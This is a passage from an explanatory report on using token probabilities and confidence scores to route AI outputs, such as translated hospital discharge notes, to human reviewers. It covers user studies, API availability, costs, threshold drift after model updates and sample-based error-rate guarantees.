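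The probability-based highlights often marked places where the model had many acceptable options, such as the name of a new variable or the start of a loop. In one task they didn't mark an obvious error, the use of "end" as a keyword, which doesn't exist in Python. Programmers largely ignored these highlights, leaving 73.9% of the improbable tokens unchanged when they were highlighted and 76.8% when they were not. Highlighting the tokens likely to need editing reduced the share left unchanged from 53.5% to 35.3%.

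The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, whereas a real product would have to predict the edits. The study shows that highlights can help if they mark likely errors, but token probabilities from Codex did not do so. Even good highlights could encourage people to stop looking too early. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character made the code pass the tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight submitted this incomplete fix, about the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted it sooner.

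### Confidence displays for medical questions

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a larger experiment and analysed how 192 people without medical training each answered eight hard medical questions. Every question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering. One group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of the argument, or each word. The word scores came from token probabilities, and the model stated its uncertainty about the answer and the steps itself.

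| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Word-level uncertainty made people agree with the model more often, though a warning should make them agree less. People who saw uncertainty for each step checked less for themselves. They clicked a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants judged the answer from the display instead of consulting other sources.

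The results also show that r can be far below 0.8. Without any display, participants rejected only about half of the model's wrong answers, and they rejected about 18% of its right ones. The cost rule above ignores that second kind of mistake. If a reviewer spoils a share f of right outputs, and each spoiled output costs as much as any other error, reviewing is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × r × C − p × f × C > c.

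With r = 0.5, f = 0.18 and the same costs as before, the threshold falls from 0.875 to 0.59. Professional reviewers should do better than these participants, but a hospital would need to measure r and f, for example by mixing notes with known errors into the translator's queue.

Reviewers may also struggle with the same outputs as the model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people relied more on recommendations with high confidence scores but made no better decisions, because they also found the low-confidence cases hard. The lowest-scored outputs may then not be the best ones to review. If p is 0.5 but reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, a review prevents an expected loss of $10, which only just covers the cost of the review. If p is 0.8 and they catch 80%, a review prevents an expected loss of $16.

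*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two experiments with more encouraging results, in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Reliability may explain the difference, since Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used uncertainty estimates typical of current models, which are often overconfident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that measuring calibration alone doesn't show how people will respond to a score. A developer should therefore test the display on its intended users.

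In the experiments on code and medical questions, people saw every output. The results are therefore more relevant to how to present outputs to reviewers, and how many errors reviewers will catch, than to whether it is safe to use a score to choose which outputs go unreviewed.

### Access to token probabilities

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's most capable models did not return token probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the absence of these probabilities among the changes in GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them from the GPT-6 family only with reasoning off, which is possible for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

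OpenAI's *Create a model response* gives a limit of 20 alternatives for each token, where alternatives are available. If the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a category, these are the 20 most probable answers, and a developer can compute the ratio or tail thinness from them. Longer answers would require a beam search, and the reference page lists no option for one. A developer could instead send the same request many times and use the distinct answers as candidates, but these might not include the most probable ones.

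Access to token probabilities can be unreliable even where the documentation allows it. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported server errors when they requested two or more alternatives per token from several GPT-5 models. Google announced token probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working overnight for the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash still returned them.

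Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned between 5 and 20 alternatives per token. These included xAI's models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. Someone who needs a true beam search can run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

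OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since October 2026, uses GPT-6 Luna to answer questions whose possible answers the developer has defined, and it provides probabilities for those answers. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) gives the example of a 0.9 probability that a photographed product is damaged. In *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains of being charged twice, and the model assigns the message to the billing department with a probability of 0.95. Software can forward such messages automatically when the probability is above a threshold and send the rest to a person.

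A hospital could use the same service to ask whether a translation contains a serious error. This would be a form of P(True) in which the model judging the translation had not written it. It would cost $0.10 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. The hospital would still have to compare the probabilities with its translators' judgements before using them in the cost rule.

### The price of many candidates

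GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's changelog. A discharge note with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output would therefore cost $0.006 to translate once and $0.60 to translate a hundred times. For a thousand notes a day, the prices without any discounts would be:

| Model | One output per note | Ten | One hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
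| GPT-6 Luna | $0.30 | $3 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $6 | $60 | $600 |

Reviewing 10% of the notes at $10 each would cost $1,000 a day, while sampling every note with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $60 a day for ten samples per note and $600 for a hundred. If an error costs $100, a hundred samples per note would pay for themselves only if the better score led reviewers to correct about six more errors a day with the same number of reviews. Ten samples would need to lead to about one more correction every two days. The delay from sampling may matter more than the price for a chatbot whose users expect an immediate reply.

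### When to check a threshold again

A threshold can stop working when the model changes. বং-সময় সংবাদ's *প্রান্তিককরণ নিখরচায় নয়*, a Bengali article about the effects of model upgrades, describes a content-moderation system that used the probability GPT-4o gave to "true", meaning that a post broke a rule. On a test set of false alarms, most of these probabilities were close to 1, but the model had often misapplied or invented a rule when the probability was lower, so the developers could flag those cases for review. After they switched to GPT-4.1-mini, every probability in the test set was essentially 100%, so no threshold could separate the cases. Three other measures based on token probabilities also failed. The developers instead required the model to quote the policy behind each decision.

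Providers can also change a model without renaming it. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 services for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in the token probabilities. At six of the ten providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. Their test uses a one-letter prompt and one output token, and running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. It compares averages because the probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests. For the same reason, an output close to the threshold might go to a reviewer on one run and not on the next.

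This test can't detect a change in the inputs. If the hospital opens a new department, its notes may be harder to translate while the model's scores stay the same, much as recalibration maps failed on other sets of maths problems. Thresholds may also need to differ between categories from the start. Unitary's *How to select thresholds* warns customers that its moderation scores are uncalibrated, so 0.7 can mean different things for different kinds of content, and advises them to set each threshold using labelled data that resemble their own. Flores and colleagues advise users of their scores to re-evaluate them on each new task. Continuing to check a random sample of released notes would reveal a rise in errors whether the model or the inputs had changed.

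### Guaranteeing an error rate

An organisation may prefer to set a maximum error rate for the outputs it releases, such as 5%, instead of estimating costs. This doesn't require calibrated scores. The organisation fixes a score threshold, then has people check a random sample of the outputs above it. If they check 59 and find no errors, it can release outputs above the threshold with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are wrong. This is because, if 5% or more were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be at most 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. If the sample contains one error, the same confidence requires checking 93 outputs, and if it contains three, 153. A 1% limit requires about 300 outputs with no errors.

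Trying many thresholds on the same labelled examples and keeping the best one would invalidate the guarantee, because one of them could pass by luck. One solution is to list the thresholds in advance and test them in order, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. The guarantee then still holds with 95% confidence for the lowest threshold that passed.

The guarantee holds for any score, but a score that ranks outputs badly leaves more work for reviewers. If a model is right 90% of the time and its score is unrelated to correctness, about 10% of the outputs above any threshold will be wrong, so the organisation will almost always have to review everything. A better score would let it release some outputs without review.

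These methods assume that the labelled outputs and future outputs are random draws from the same population. A new model or a new kind of document can break that assumption, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across all released outputs. If 95% of the released notes come from departments with an error rate of 2% and the rest come from one with a rate of 40%, the overall rate is 3.9%, which is within the 5% limit. The hospital could protect that department's patients by setting a separate threshold for the department's notes, but it would need enough labelled examples from that department.
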